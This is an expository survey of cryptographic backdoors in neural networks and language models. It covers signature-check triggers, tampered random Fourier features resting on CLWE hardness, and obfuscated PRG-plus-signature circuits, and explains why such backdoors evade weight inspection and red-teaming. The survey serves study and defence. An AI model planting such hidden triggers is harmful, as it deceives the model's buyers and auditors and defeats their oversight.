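# Cryptographic and obfuscation-based backdoors in transformers and language models

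## Backdoors and the cryptography used to hide them

A backdoor is a modification that makes a machine-learning model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger, while the model works as users expect on all other inputs. Most backdoor research has alternated between methods for planting backdoors and methods for detecting them, each defeating the last. Since 2022, researchers in a smaller, more theoretical line of work have studied whether a backdoor can be hidden so well that finding it would require breaking well-tested cryptography.

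*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with a bank that wants to automate its lending. The bank hires an outside AI consultancy to build a model that predicts the probability of default for each application. The consultancy delivers an accurate model but plants a backdoor in it, so that a slight change to any applicant's file, say to the salary or address, gets the application approved. The consultancy can then sell guaranteed approval to customers by telling them which details to change.

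The adjusted details are the trigger. Computing them requires the backdoor key, a secret that only the consultancy holds. The bank's options depend on its access to the model. With black-box access, it can submit applications and read the answers, but it cannot see the weights, which are the numbers set during training. With white-box access, it has the full description of the model, including its architecture and weights.

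The bank will test the model on past applications before relying on it, but this only measures performance on the applications that customers usually send, which do not include triggered ones. If a randomly chosen application matches the trigger with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a bank that tests a billion applications has less than one chance in 10²¹ of hitting the trigger. The measured accuracy is still correct, because a model that misbehaves on so few inputs is as accurate as the honest model, meaning the one that the agreed procedure yields when nobody tampers.

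A crude backdoor of this sort needs no cryptography. The consultancy adds a rule that if the least significant digits of the file contain a certain password, the model gives the answer specified by the neighbouring digits. Kalavasis and colleagues point out two faults in this design. A bank with white-box access can read the rule, including the password, and anyone who learns the password can use it on any application.

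### The cryptographic notions

Cryptographers usually show that an attack would take too long, rather than that it is impossible. They make "too long" precise by defining an efficient algorithm as one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the problem size n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method is efficient because it takes about n² steps, whereas trying every n-bit password is inefficient because it takes up to 2ⁿ. At n = 100, the multiplication takes about 10,000 steps and the password search up to about 10³⁰.

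An attacker can always guess, so security definitions allow a negligible chance of success. A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. For example, the chance of guessing an n-bit password in one try is 2⁻ⁿ, which is negligible. A 1/n² chance is too large to be negligible because an attacker can feasibly make n² attempts and expect to succeed about once.

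Computational indistinguishability says when two sources of data count as the same for all practical purposes. Picture a game in which an algorithm A receives a sample Z from one of two distributions, P or Q, and answers 0 or 1. Its advantage is

|Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from P] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from Q]|.

Two distributions P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm has only a negligible advantage over guessing at telling which one a sample came from. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are distinguishable, because counting heads over 100,000 flips separates them almost without error. For hidden backdoors, P is the distribution of honest models and Q is the distribution of backdoored ones.

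A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. The usual candidate is multiplication of two large prime numbers. A computer can multiply them quickly, but nobody has published an efficient algorithm for recovering the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. Cryptographers can use one-way functions to build a pseudorandom generator (PRG), which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from random. For example, a generator with a 128-bit seed and a 1,000-bit output can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so almost no string of that length is a possible output. Someone with unlimited time could check whether the generator can produce a given string by trying every seed, but an efficient algorithm can do hardly better than guess.

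Digital signatures can also be built from one-way functions. The signer holds a private signing key and publishes a matching verification key. A software company, for example, signs each update, and any phone with the verification key can check that the update is genuine. Even an attacker who has seen signatures on many messages of their choice has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new one. Signatures are useful for a backdoor because the check can be visible to everyone without enabling others to produce valid signatures.

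Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would settle the open problem of whether P equals NP. The theorems about hidden backdoors are therefore conditional. They are reductions, which show that anyone who could find the backdoor efficiently could also forge signatures or solve some other problem that specialists have long failed to solve.

### A signature check beside the model

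*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) brought these notions to machine learning and gave the first formal definition of an undetectable backdoor. The bank example also comes from this paper. Its first, simple construction uses a checksum. The attacker divides the coordinates of an input into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits, one for each group. A small circuit beside the model counts the non-negative coordinates in each group and tests whether the pattern of odd and even counts matches the secret string. For any given input, a randomly chosen string matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The attacker, who knows the string, can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group. When the check passes, a switch replaces the model's answer with the sign of one further coordinate, which the attacker has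 set as she likes.

This backdoor already defeats an accuracy test, but it still has the faults of the password. Anyone who reads the network can find the secret string, and so can anyone who studies enough triggered inputs.

Replacing the checksum with a signature cures part of the trouble. Goldwasser and colleagues treat each input x as having three parts: the main content w, one bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and a space σ long enough for a signature. If h is the original model, with outputs between −1 and 1, and vk the verification key, the backdoored model computes

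- (−1)ʸ, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y) under vk;
- h(x), otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key. To trigger the backdoor on a given application, the attacker picks y, signs w together with y, and writes the signature into σ. With an n-bit signature, she changes at most n + 1 positions of the input.

Black-box access provably cannot reveal this backdoor, because the backdoored model and the original give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the signing key would have forged a signature, which no efficient algorithm can do except with negligible probability. Because the verification key is public by design, even someone with the full description of the backdoored model cannot find an input on which it differs from the original. Seeing leaked triggered inputs does not help anyone create new ones, since old signatures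 cannot be used to forge others. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

The construction applies to any model whose inputs have room for a signature, which takes several hundred spare bits. Images have that room, but a bank's loan form with a name, age, income, address and loan amount may not.

In most natural implementations, training the model further does not remove the backdoor. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its effect on the model's errors, and on ordinary data the signature check always rejects, so its weights have no effect and do not change. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more general result. If three copies of any network run side by side and a final unit takes the majority vote, slightly changing any single weight does not affect the output. Every gradient is therefore zero and further training does not alter the network, though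 a buyer who tried it would presumably notice the lack of change. They do offer one remedy that does not depend on detection, which is to average the model's answers over small random changes to the input. Averaging cancels any trigger much smaller than the added noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for a larger trigger, and more noise reduces accuracy.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the signature version for image classifiers. They hid a message and its signature in the least significant bits of an image's pixels, where the eye cannot see them. A decoder extracts both, and a verification program running next to the classifier overrides its answer if the signature is valid. They then put the same machinery to three protective uses. In a watermark, the owner of a model proves ownership by presenting signatures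 that make it return agreed labels on a special set of images. In user authentication the logic runs the other way round, and anyone without a valid key gets useless answers. To trace leaks, the owner gives each customer a copy that returns its own distinctive labels on the special images. The accuracies they measured, in per cent, on the small images of CIFAR-10 and the larger ones of ImageNet were:

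| Use | CIFAR-10: valid signature or key | CIFAR-10: missing or wrong | ImageNet: valid signature or key | ImageNet: missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.80 | 92.29 | 1.03 | 80.11 |
| Watermark | 100 | 14 | 100 | 0 |
| User authentication | 92.26 | 9.91 | 80.11 | 0.09 |
| Leak tracing (average) | 100 | 10.04 | 100 | 0.10 |

Most of these figures follow from the design, since the classifier is untouched and the verifier takes over. The signature sizes and extraction times are more informative. One of the signature schemes, Dilithium2, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, too long to fit into a CIFAR-10 image. Dang, Lichtinger and colleagues (2024) set out a US standard based on the same family of schemes in *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature*, and expect it to withstand even large quantum computers. On ImageNet, extracting a Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times as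 long as running the classifier. A bank timing its model's answers might well notice the delay, although Ngo and colleagues expect parallel or more efficient decoding to reduce it. All four uses also require that outsiders have only black-box access, because the verifier is a separate block that someone holding the files could find and remove.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

Against white-box access Goldwasser and colleagues needed a different idea, and they found one that works for a restricted kind of model. Random Fourier features is a method for training a network with a single hidden layer. The trainer draws the hidden weights at random and never changes them; only the output weights learn from data. With hidden weight vectors gᵢ, random shifts bᵢ and output weights wᵢ, the classifier is

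h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, independently in every coordinate.

The dishonest trainer first picks a secret vector k, the backdoor key. She then draws the gᵢ from a distribution that resembles the Gaussian but in which ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ always lies extremely close to a whole number plus one half. To trigger the backdoor she adds k to the input. Inside each cosine the argument then moves by 2π times a whole number and a half, which is an odd multiple of π, and a cosine shifted by an odd multiple of π changes sign:

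cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + k⟩ + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Every term of the sum changes sign, so the sum does too, and a rejection becomes an approval, provided the original sum was not too close to zero. This works however the output weights were obtained. The trainer can use exactly the data the client supplied and run exactly the agreed program. She can even reveal her random draws afterwards, because they look like honest draws.

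Detecting the tampered weights is closely related to continuous learning with errors (CLWE), a problem introduced in *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020). The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where each y is a Gaussian vector, and must decide whether the z values are uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1 or fractional parts of γ⟨y, s⟩ + e. Here s is a fixed secret direction, γ is a scaling factor and e is a little noise. In the second case, keeping only the vectors y for which z is near one half gives essentially the tampered weights. Along s, these weights lie in thin, evenly spaced layers called Gaussian pancakes, but in every other direction they look like an ordinary Gaussian cloud. In high dimension, there are far too many directions to try. An efficient test that distinguished backdoored networks from honest ones would also distinguish the pancakes from the cloud.

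Bruna and colleagues showed that an efficient solution to CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) strengthened the case that CLWE is hard by adding a reduction from the standard learning-with-errors problem. The hardness of CLWE is still an assumption, but if it were false, a good deal of deployed cryptography would be undermined too.

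The result also bears on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Some training methods guarantee robustness to such changes. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that an undetectable backdoor for a perfectly robust method would produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. The client would have to control the randomness used in training, for instance by supplying it, as well as check that the trainer ran the right program on the right data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, also emphasizes the role of randomness, arguing that the 2022 backdoor enters through the random draws, whereas one that enters only through the labels of poisoned training data cannot have this kind of cryptographic hardness.

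### What remained open for deep networks

The signature backdoor can be added to nearly any model, but inspecting the weights reveals it. The random Fourier features backdoor stays hidden even under such inspection, but it sits in a network with one hidden layer that is never trained. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a second white-box construction for networks of ReLU units, the simple on-off units common in deep learning, again with a single random hidden layer. Practitioners also start deep networks from random weights, but they then adjust all the layers over many rounds of gradient descent. The 2022 work left open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive that training.

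The white-box backdoor is also weaker in use. An observer who sees one input before and after the backdoor is applied can subtract the two to recover the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report a more serious problem in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. In the CLWE construction, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The theorem about detection still holds, but the key then gives its holder little advantage.

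Bogdanov and colleagues have since built a backdoor for a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. Their backdoor makes two distant inputs produce almost the same output, whereas the consultancy would want two similar applications to produce opposite outputs.

One way to hide a backdoor in a general deep network is to keep the signature check and obfuscate the network so that nobody can recognise the check. Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscation when they asked whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, but they judged the guarantees of indistinguishability obfuscation, the leading formal version, too weak to achieve both properties by themselves. Kalavasis and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the honest trainer also obfuscates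 the network before release, so the backdoored network is compared with an obfuscated honest one.

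## Three properties a hidden backdoor can have

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of efficient algorithms called Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor trains a model h̃ and outputs the backdoor key. Activate takes an ordinary input x and the key, and returns an input x′, within a fixed small distance γ of x, on which h̃ gives the opposite answer. In the bank example, the consultancy runs Backdoor once, before delivery, and Activate once for every customer who pays. If the model outputs a number, such as a probability of default, the attacker also specifies which end of the scale she wants when running Activate, and the output on x′ must be close to that end.

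This definition doesn't require a backdoor to be secret. Even a program with its password written in a comment satisfies it. Secrecy comes from three other properties, and a backdoor can have any one of them without the other two.

### Undetectable

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same procedure run twice on the same data yields two different models. The agreed procedure, Train, therefore produces a probability distribution over models, and Backdoor produces another. In the definition that Kalavasis and colleagues take over from the 2022 work, a backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution and every efficient algorithm A,

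|Pr[A(h) = 1 when h comes from Train] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1 when h̃ comes from Backdoor]| ≤ negl(λ).

Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys, and negl(λ) is a negligible function of it. An answer of 1 can be read as "this model has a backdoor". White-box and black-box undetectability differ only in A's access to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker variant for a buyer who sees only averages, such as the error rate on a test set.

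The formula implies that anything an efficient test can measure must come out the same for honest and backdoored models. An undetectable backdoor therefore cannot reduce accuracy. If honest models were right 95% of the time and backdoored ones 90%, a few thousand test cases would be enough to tell them apart.

The definition compares distributions because undetectability makes no sense for a single network. For any particular backdoored network, there is a very short, efficient program that outputs 1 on exactly that network and 0 on all others, even if nobody knows how to write it in advance. Such a program is useless once Backdoor draws a fresh key for every model, because it recognises only one of an astronomical number of possible networks.

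For the same reason, "undetectable" has no meaning until the honest training procedure is fixed. The signature check that sits beside the model is an example. If the contract calls for a plain network with a given number of layers, the bank will notice the extra block at once. But the contract might instead tell the trainer to attach a signature check to every model, with fresh keys, and then destroy the signing key. A consultancy that follows every other step but keeps the key delivers a model from exactly the honest distribution. No test of the model can then reveal the backdoor, however long it runs, even though the check is in plain view. A bank would be foolish to sign this contract, but the backdoor is undetectable with respect to it. The first thing to look for in any undetectability theorem is therefore how it defines Train, the honest training procedure.

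Bogdanov and colleagues use a different standard for their backdoor in networks with a random compressing first layer. They prove that the distributions of backdoored and clean networks are statistically close, so even a detector with unlimited computing time gains only a small advantage. The usual standard covers only detectors with limited computing time, but it requires their advantage to be negligible in the cryptographic sense, which this one is not. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the best possible advantage is about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. A simple test roughly achieves this by adding up the squares of the first-layer weights, since the total is on average slightly smaller in backdoored networks. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the advantage is around 0.1, ignoring constants.

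Experiments can show whether a construction works in code, but they cannot establish undetectability, because the definition covers every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the Fourier-feature backdoor with two standard Python libraries, which suggests that an ordinary programmer could carry out the attack. They ran statistical tests on the weights and, separately, on the models' answers, and found no evidence of a detectable difference. The claim that no efficient test would succeed still depends on CLWE being hard, which they did not examine.

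### Unelicitable

A backdoor is unelicitable if nobody without the key can efficiently find an input that activates it. In symbols, for every efficient algorithm A that receives the full description of h̃ but not the key,

Pr[A(h̃) outputs an input that activates the backdoor] ≤ negl(λ).

This formula does not involve an honest model, so the searcher may know that the model contains a backdoor, and even where it is, and still fail to activate it. The signature backdoor has this property because the searcher would have to forge a signature to activate it. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024) aimed for this property with hand-built cryptographic circuits in transformers. Bogdanov and colleagues list the paper among works that, to their knowledge, lack provable guarantees of undetectability.

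If a program contains a check that each input either passes or fails, it is clear which inputs activate the backdoor. It is less clear for the Fourier-feature backdoor, where the attacker adds the key k to an input. Every input x′ is then the triggered version of another input, x′ − k, so no input is triggered by itself. Activation can only be identified from pairs of nearby inputs that get opposite answers. But such pairs are ordinary adversarial examples, and many honestly trained networks have plenty of them. An outsider who finds one has achieved the same result as the key holder without learning anything about the key.

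Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with what an outsider can do. Suppose the key holder can bring the outputs for two different inputs within a distance δ₀ of each other, while no efficient outsider, even with all the weights, can bring the outputs for any two different inputs within δ₁, except with negligible probability. The strength is the ratio δ₁/δ₀, and they consider a backdoor meaningful only if it exceeds 1. They prove a lower bound on the strength of their own construction that grows exponentially with n/m. The Fourier-feature backdoor has a strength below 1 because outsiders can do better than the key holder.

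Undetectability does imply unelicitability when honest models contain no inputs of the kind the attacker exploits. Suppose Train always produces perfectly robust classifiers, and somebody had an efficient method for finding adversarial pairs in the backdoored ones. They could run it on an unknown model and check whether the model gives the two inputs opposite answers. An honest model never would, so the method would detect the backdoor. The argument fails if honest models also have adversarial examples, because the search then succeeds on both kinds of model.

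### Non-replicable

Every customer of the consultancy receives an application containing a trigger, and some of these applications will leak. If the backdoor is non-replicable, the leaked applications don't help anyone make new triggers.

The formal definition compares an attacker who has seen triggered inputs with one who has not. In the "ideal" setting, the attacker receives only the model h̃. In the "real" setting, she also has access to Activate, though not to the key. She can submit any polynomial number of inputs, choosing each after seeing the results of the last, and she gets back the triggered versions. In both settings she wins if she produces a pair (x, x′) with

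‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x) ≠ h̃(x′).

Let p_ideal and p_real be the probabilities of winning. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker in the real setting, there is an efficient attacker in the ideal setting such that

p_real − p_ideal ≤ negl(λ).

Kalavasis and colleagues forbid the real attacker to use an output of Activate as x′, so that she can't win by returning something she was given. The ban must also cover x. Otherwise she could submit one of her inputs, receive its triggered version, and return the triggered version as x and her original input as x′.

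The definition limits the difference between p_real and p_ideal, instead of p_real alone, because adversarial examples can let an outsider fool the model without leaked triggers. If an outsider can already do so 30% of the time, it would be unreasonable to demand that someone with leaked triggers never fool it. With p_ideal = 0.3, a backdoor passes if p_real is also 0.3 and fails if p_real is 1. A drawback is that a backdoor also passes if it is so badly hidden that leaked triggers don't help an attacker.

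### Four cases that separate them

We assume below that the honest model is robust and contains no checks of its own, so a small change to the input can change the answer only through the backdoor.

In the simplest case, a 128-bit password left in plain sight triggers the backdoor. A bank with white-box access can read and use the password, so the backdoor is neither undetectable nor unelicitable. It is still formally non-replicable, because p_ideal is already 1 and p_real can't be higher. A bank with only black-box access has no realistic chance of guessing 128 bits, so it can neither detect nor trigger the backdoor. But the backdoor is then replicable, because comparing one leaked application with its original reveals the password.

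Anyone who reads the program can see a signature check, but satisfying it requires a secret key. A backdoor that uses this check is detectable, unelicitable and non-replicable. A small change removes the last property. Suppose the program stores f(s) instead of a verification key, where s is a random password and f is a one-way function, and approves any application whose last bits f maps to f(s). Someone who reads the program still can't find a working password without inverting f. But every triggered application now contains s, so anyone who sees one can copy s into other applications.

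In the remaining case, the backdoor's condition is hidden and the same trigger works on every input. This backdoor is undetectable, and by the argument above it is also unelicitable if honest models are robust. It is replicable, because anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can find the trigger and reuse it.

| Case, with white-box access | Undetectable | Unelicitable | Non-replicable |
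|---|---|---|---|
| Password in plain sight | No | No | Yes, but only because anyone can read the password |
| Visible signature check | No | Yes | Yes |
| Visible check of f(s), one shared password | No | Yes | No |
| Hidden condition, one trigger for all inputs | Yes | Yes, if honest models are robust | No |

The Fourier-feature backdoor would fit the bottom row, but its honest models are not robust, so it also lacks unelicitability. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor also works by adding a fixed vector, so a single pair reveals it too. They suggest a trainer could use the vector to prove ownership of a model. For repeated use, they would add zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show a checker that they know a secret without disclosing it.

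An attacker who wants all three properties needs a hidden condition that also requires a new signature for each input. Kalavasis and colleagues build this for classifiers. They leave non-replicability for language models to future work, because it is not clear which part of a text could serve the same purpose as the least significant digits in a loan application.

### What each property defeats

Inspecting the weights does not reveal an undetectable backdoor. A scanner that flagged 90% of backdoored models would also flag about 90% of clean ones, with only a negligible difference, so the bank would learn nothing from an alarm. The bank can still take countermeasures that don't require detection, such as adding noise to every input.

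Unelicitability defeats red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour before a model goes into use. It also defeats automated search, including methods that use the weights to work out which changes to the input would make a bad answer more likely. A clean result from either is therefore very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. However, a bank could still reject the model because it contains an unexplained block.

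Non-replicability means that a leaked trigger cannot be reused on other inputs. This protects the consultancy's income, since customers cannot resell what they bought, but it also makes the backdoor harder for the bank to study. The bank has only the triggered applications it catches, whereas a replicable backdoor would let it produce thousands more from one intercepted application and its original. The bank may still be able to recognise a trigger in an application it has received, since none of the three definitions rules this out.

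An auditor who finds a suspicious component may still not know what it does. If she finds a signature verifier attached to the loan model, she cannot tell its purpose from the verifier alone, because Ngo and colleagues used the same machinery for an attack, for watermarking and for user authentication. Watching it run won't help either, because it rejects every input she can produce. If the code is readable, she can bypass the check and see which answer follows, since unelicitability concerns inputs and does not prevent her from editing the program. In a large network with unlabeled parts, she may have only a group of weights that never affects the output on any test, which could be a backdoor or a harmless leftover of training. She could delete the weights without understanding them and lose nothing on ordinary applications, but she would not know which past decisions to review.

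The Fourier-feature backdoor doesn't even have a separate component for her to find or delete. Collins and colleagues point out that the model contains no branch that tests for the key. It applies the same formula to every input, and the trainer has tampered with every hidden weight vector.

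## How obfuscation hides a planted condition in a circuit

The signature check beside a model fails under white-box access because anyone who opens the files can read it. An obfuscator would prevent this by turning a program into one that behaves the same and has a comparable running time but is very hard to understand. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) traces the wish for such a tool back to the 1976 paper that introduced public-key cryptography. The difficulty has been to define "very hard to understand" in a way that is both useful and achievable.

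Cryptographers define obfuscation for Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn input bits into output bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Kalavasis and colleagues convert a trained network into a circuit, plant the backdoor in it, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a network, so their proof of undetectability is about circuits.

### Virtual black boxes and indistinguishability

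The most ambitious definition, the virtual black box, requires that whatever someone can compute from the obfuscated program, they could also compute by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. Such an obfuscator would solve the consultancy's problem. Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that nobody can detect a signature backdoor through queries, and with a virtual black box, white-box access would reveal no more than queries do.

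*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) proved that no obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box. A simplified version of its counterexample is a program with two modes and two secret strings, a and b. In the first mode, it returns b if the input is a, and 0 otherwise. In the second mode, it takes another program as input, runs it on a, and prints both secrets if the result is b. Someone who can only send queries learns nothing, because they would have to guess a or b. But someone who has the code, however scrambled, can give the program its own code as input in the second mode, and it will print both secrets. The counterexample is contrived, and it doesn't rule out virtual black boxes for particular kinds of program.

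The same work introduced a weaker definition, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised algorithm that meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C, the obfuscated circuit iO(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
- If two circuits C₀ and C₁ have the same size, the same input and output lengths, and the same output on every input, then for every efficient algorithm A, |Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ).

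Jain and colleagues illustrate this with two ways to compute one polynomial: (x + y)¹⁶ − (x − y)¹⁶ and its eight-term expansion, 32x¹⁵y + 1120x¹³y³ + … + 32xy¹⁵. Expanding everything would hide which formula the programmer started from, since both have the same expanded form, but for polynomials in many variables that form can be exponentially long. iO is a substitute that is feasible to compute. No efficient algorithm can tell which formula an obfuscated version came from, even though the two obfuscated versions aren't identical.

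iO does not promise to hide any particular secret. If every program with a certain behaviour reveals a password, the obfuscated program reveals it too. iO hides a secret only if some other program of the same size behaves identically and doesn't contain it. This is an obstacle for the consultancy, because a backdoored model and a clean one give different answers on triggered inputs. A single such input is enough to take the pair outside the definition.

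iO alone also doesn't guarantee that any problem is computationally hard. If efficient algorithms could solve every problem in NP, iO would still exist, because an obfuscator could compute a standard form for each circuit, but no cryptographic secret would be safe. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume one-way functions as well as iO.

### From broken candidates to standard assumptions

For more than a decade after 2001, nobody had a candidate construction of iO. The first mathematical one appeared in 2013, and many others followed. Most relied on new algebraic objects called multilinear maps, and cryptographers repeatedly broke and repaired them. Programmers' practical obfuscation methods have done no better. Jain and colleagues report that a 2021 contest for such methods received 97 entries, and that attackers broke all of them before it closed.

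Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction whose security follows from problems that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. They assume that the following four things are true:

- **Learning with errors.** No efficient algorithm can tell linear equations in a secret vector, each with a small error added, from random ones.
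- **Learning parity with noise over large fields.** The same holds when most of the equations are exact and a small random fraction contain an arbitrary error.
- **A local PRG.** Some pseudorandom generator stretches n bits to n^(1+τ) bits, for a constant τ > 0, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits.
- **Decision linear.** In certain groups built from elliptic curves, someone who sees g, gˣ, gʸ, gˣʳ and gʸˢ cannot efficiently tell gʳ⁺ˢ from a random group element.

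Each assumption must hold in a subexponential form, meaning that an efficient attacker's advantage must be smaller than 2^(−λ^ε) for some ε > 0. This is stricter than requiring the advantage to be negligible.

Jain, Lin and Sahai later removed learning with errors from the list of assumptions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) then replaced the local PRG with a second variant of learning parity with noise. Assuming that iO exists is therefore much safer than it was in 2015, although Bogdanov and colleagues describe the known constructions as far from practical.

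All three versions use the decision linear assumption, which a large quantum computer would break. A bank that kept a model obfuscated this way might be able to find the backdoor years later with such a computer. Other researchers have proposed constructions based only on lattices, which may resist quantum computers, but Jain and colleagues point out that these constructions needed new hardness assumptions.

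### The planted circuit

Kalavasis and colleagues divide the input x into the main content x_C and two spare fields, x_PRG and x_S. x_PRG has λ₁ bits, and x_S is large enough to hold a signature. In a loan application, the main content is the most significant digits, and the spare fields use the least significant ones.

The attacker draws a random seed s* of λ₁ bits and computes y* = PRG(s*), which has 2λ₁ bits. She also generates a signing key and its verification key pk. If C is the original circuit and Ĉ is the program she wants to run on triggered inputs, the backdoored circuit C̃ computes

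- Ĉ(x_C), if PRG(x_PRG) = y* and x_S is a valid signature of x_C under pk;
- C(x), otherwise.

For a loan classifier, Ĉ can ignore its input and always approve. For a language model, it is a second, malicious model.

The backdoor key consists of s* and the signing key. To trigger the backdoor on a given application, the attacker writes s* into x_PRG, signs x_C, and writes the signature into x_S. The circuit contains only y* and pk.

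The signature check makes the backdoor non-replicable, as in the 2022 construction, but it cannot make the backdoor undetectable. Every verification key has valid signatures, so some inputs will pass the check, and a circuit with only this check never behaves exactly like the clean one. The iO guarantee applies only to circuits that behave identically, so it does not cover this pair.

The PRG check solves this problem because some stored strings have a seed that produces them and others don't. If no seed produces the stored string, no input can pass the check. The planted condition requires both checks to pass, so the signature check then has no effect either.

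Storing the output of an ordinary one-way function would not be enough, because some one-way functions are permutations, in which every string is the output of exactly one input. A one-way permutation would protect the password equally well, but every stored value would have a matching password, so there would be no harmless circuit to compare with the backdoored one.

### Why a hard puzzle is not enough

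Kalavasis and colleagues motivate the PRG with a simpler design that fails. It uses a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. The formula

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b)

is satisfiable, because it is true when a and b are both true. Adding "and (not a or not b)" makes it unsatisfiable. Two variables have only four possible assignments, but 128 variables have 2¹²⁸, and nobody knows an algorithm that is efficient on all formulas.

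In this design, the circuit contains a formula and runs Ĉ whenever the input includes an assignment that satisfies the formula. The attacker uses a satisfiable formula and keeps the satisfying assignment as her key. An honest trainer uses an unsatisfiable formula, so there is no backdoor. Since satisfiability is hard to decide, it seems no efficient algorithm could tell the two circuits apart.

Undetectability requires average-case hardness; worst-case hardness is not enough. The attacker first fixes a method of generating circuits, and every efficient algorithm must then do hardly better than guessing on the circuits that method generates. If satisfiability is hard only in the worst case, every efficient algorithm gets some formula wrong, but that formula can be different for each algorithm and may be one that no attacker would ever produce.

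If the attacker uses the same formula in every model, a short program with the solution built in detects the backdoor. She could instead generate a new formula for each model, but she needs to know its solution, and the obvious way to generate a formula with a known solution reveals that solution.

Suppose she picks a secret assignment of 128 variables and draws random clauses of three variables each, keeping only those that the assignment satisfies. The three variables in a clause can be plain or negated in eight combinations. The secret assignment rules out one of these, and in each position four of the remaining seven agree with it. A variable that occurs 1,000 times will therefore appear in the form that agrees with the assignment about 571 times, compared with 500 in a formula of unrestricted random clauses. The difference is more than four standard deviations, so a bank that counted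 occurrences could recover the whole secret assignment.

Better ways of generating formulas may avoid this flaw, but nobody has shown that the worst-case hardness of satisfiability guarantees that such a method exists. A PRG that is assumed to be secure provides one. Whether any seed produces a given string y is a satisfiability problem, because a formula can describe every gate of the generator. The formula has a solution if y is an output of the generator, and almost certainly has none if y is a random string twice as long as the seed. By the definition of a PRG, no efficient algorithm can tell these two kinds of formula apart when the strings are drawn at random.

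### The proof

Theorem 3.2 of Kalavasis and colleagues says that for every efficient algorithm A,

|Pr[A(iO(C)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C̃)) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ) + negl(λ₁),

where λ is the security parameter of the obfuscator and λ₁ is the length of the PRG seed. For any string y of 2λ₁ bits, let C_y be the planted circuit with y stored in place of y*. The backdoored circuit C̃ is then C_y with y = PRG(s*). The proof compares it with the clean circuit by way of a third circuit, C_r, in which r is a truly random string. Nobody ever delivers C_r to a customer. It exists only for the sake of the argument.

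**Replacing the stored string.** If an efficient detector A could tell iO(C̃) from iO(C_r), an attacker could use it to break the PRG. Given a string z that is either a PRG output or truly random, the attacker chooses her own signature keys, builds C_z, obfuscates it and runs A on the result. If z is a PRG output, A receives exactly a backdoored circuit, and if z is random, A receives iO(C_r). Any advantage A has is therefore also an advantage against the PRG, so it must be negligible. The argument works because the attacker can build C_z from z without knowing the seed.

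There are 2^λ₁ seeds, so the PRG has at most 2^λ₁ different outputs among the 2^(2λ₁) strings of length 2λ₁. A random r is therefore an output of the PRG with probability at most 2^(−λ₁). If r is not an output, no value of x_PRG can pass the check, so Ĉ never runs and C_r gives the same answer as C on every input.

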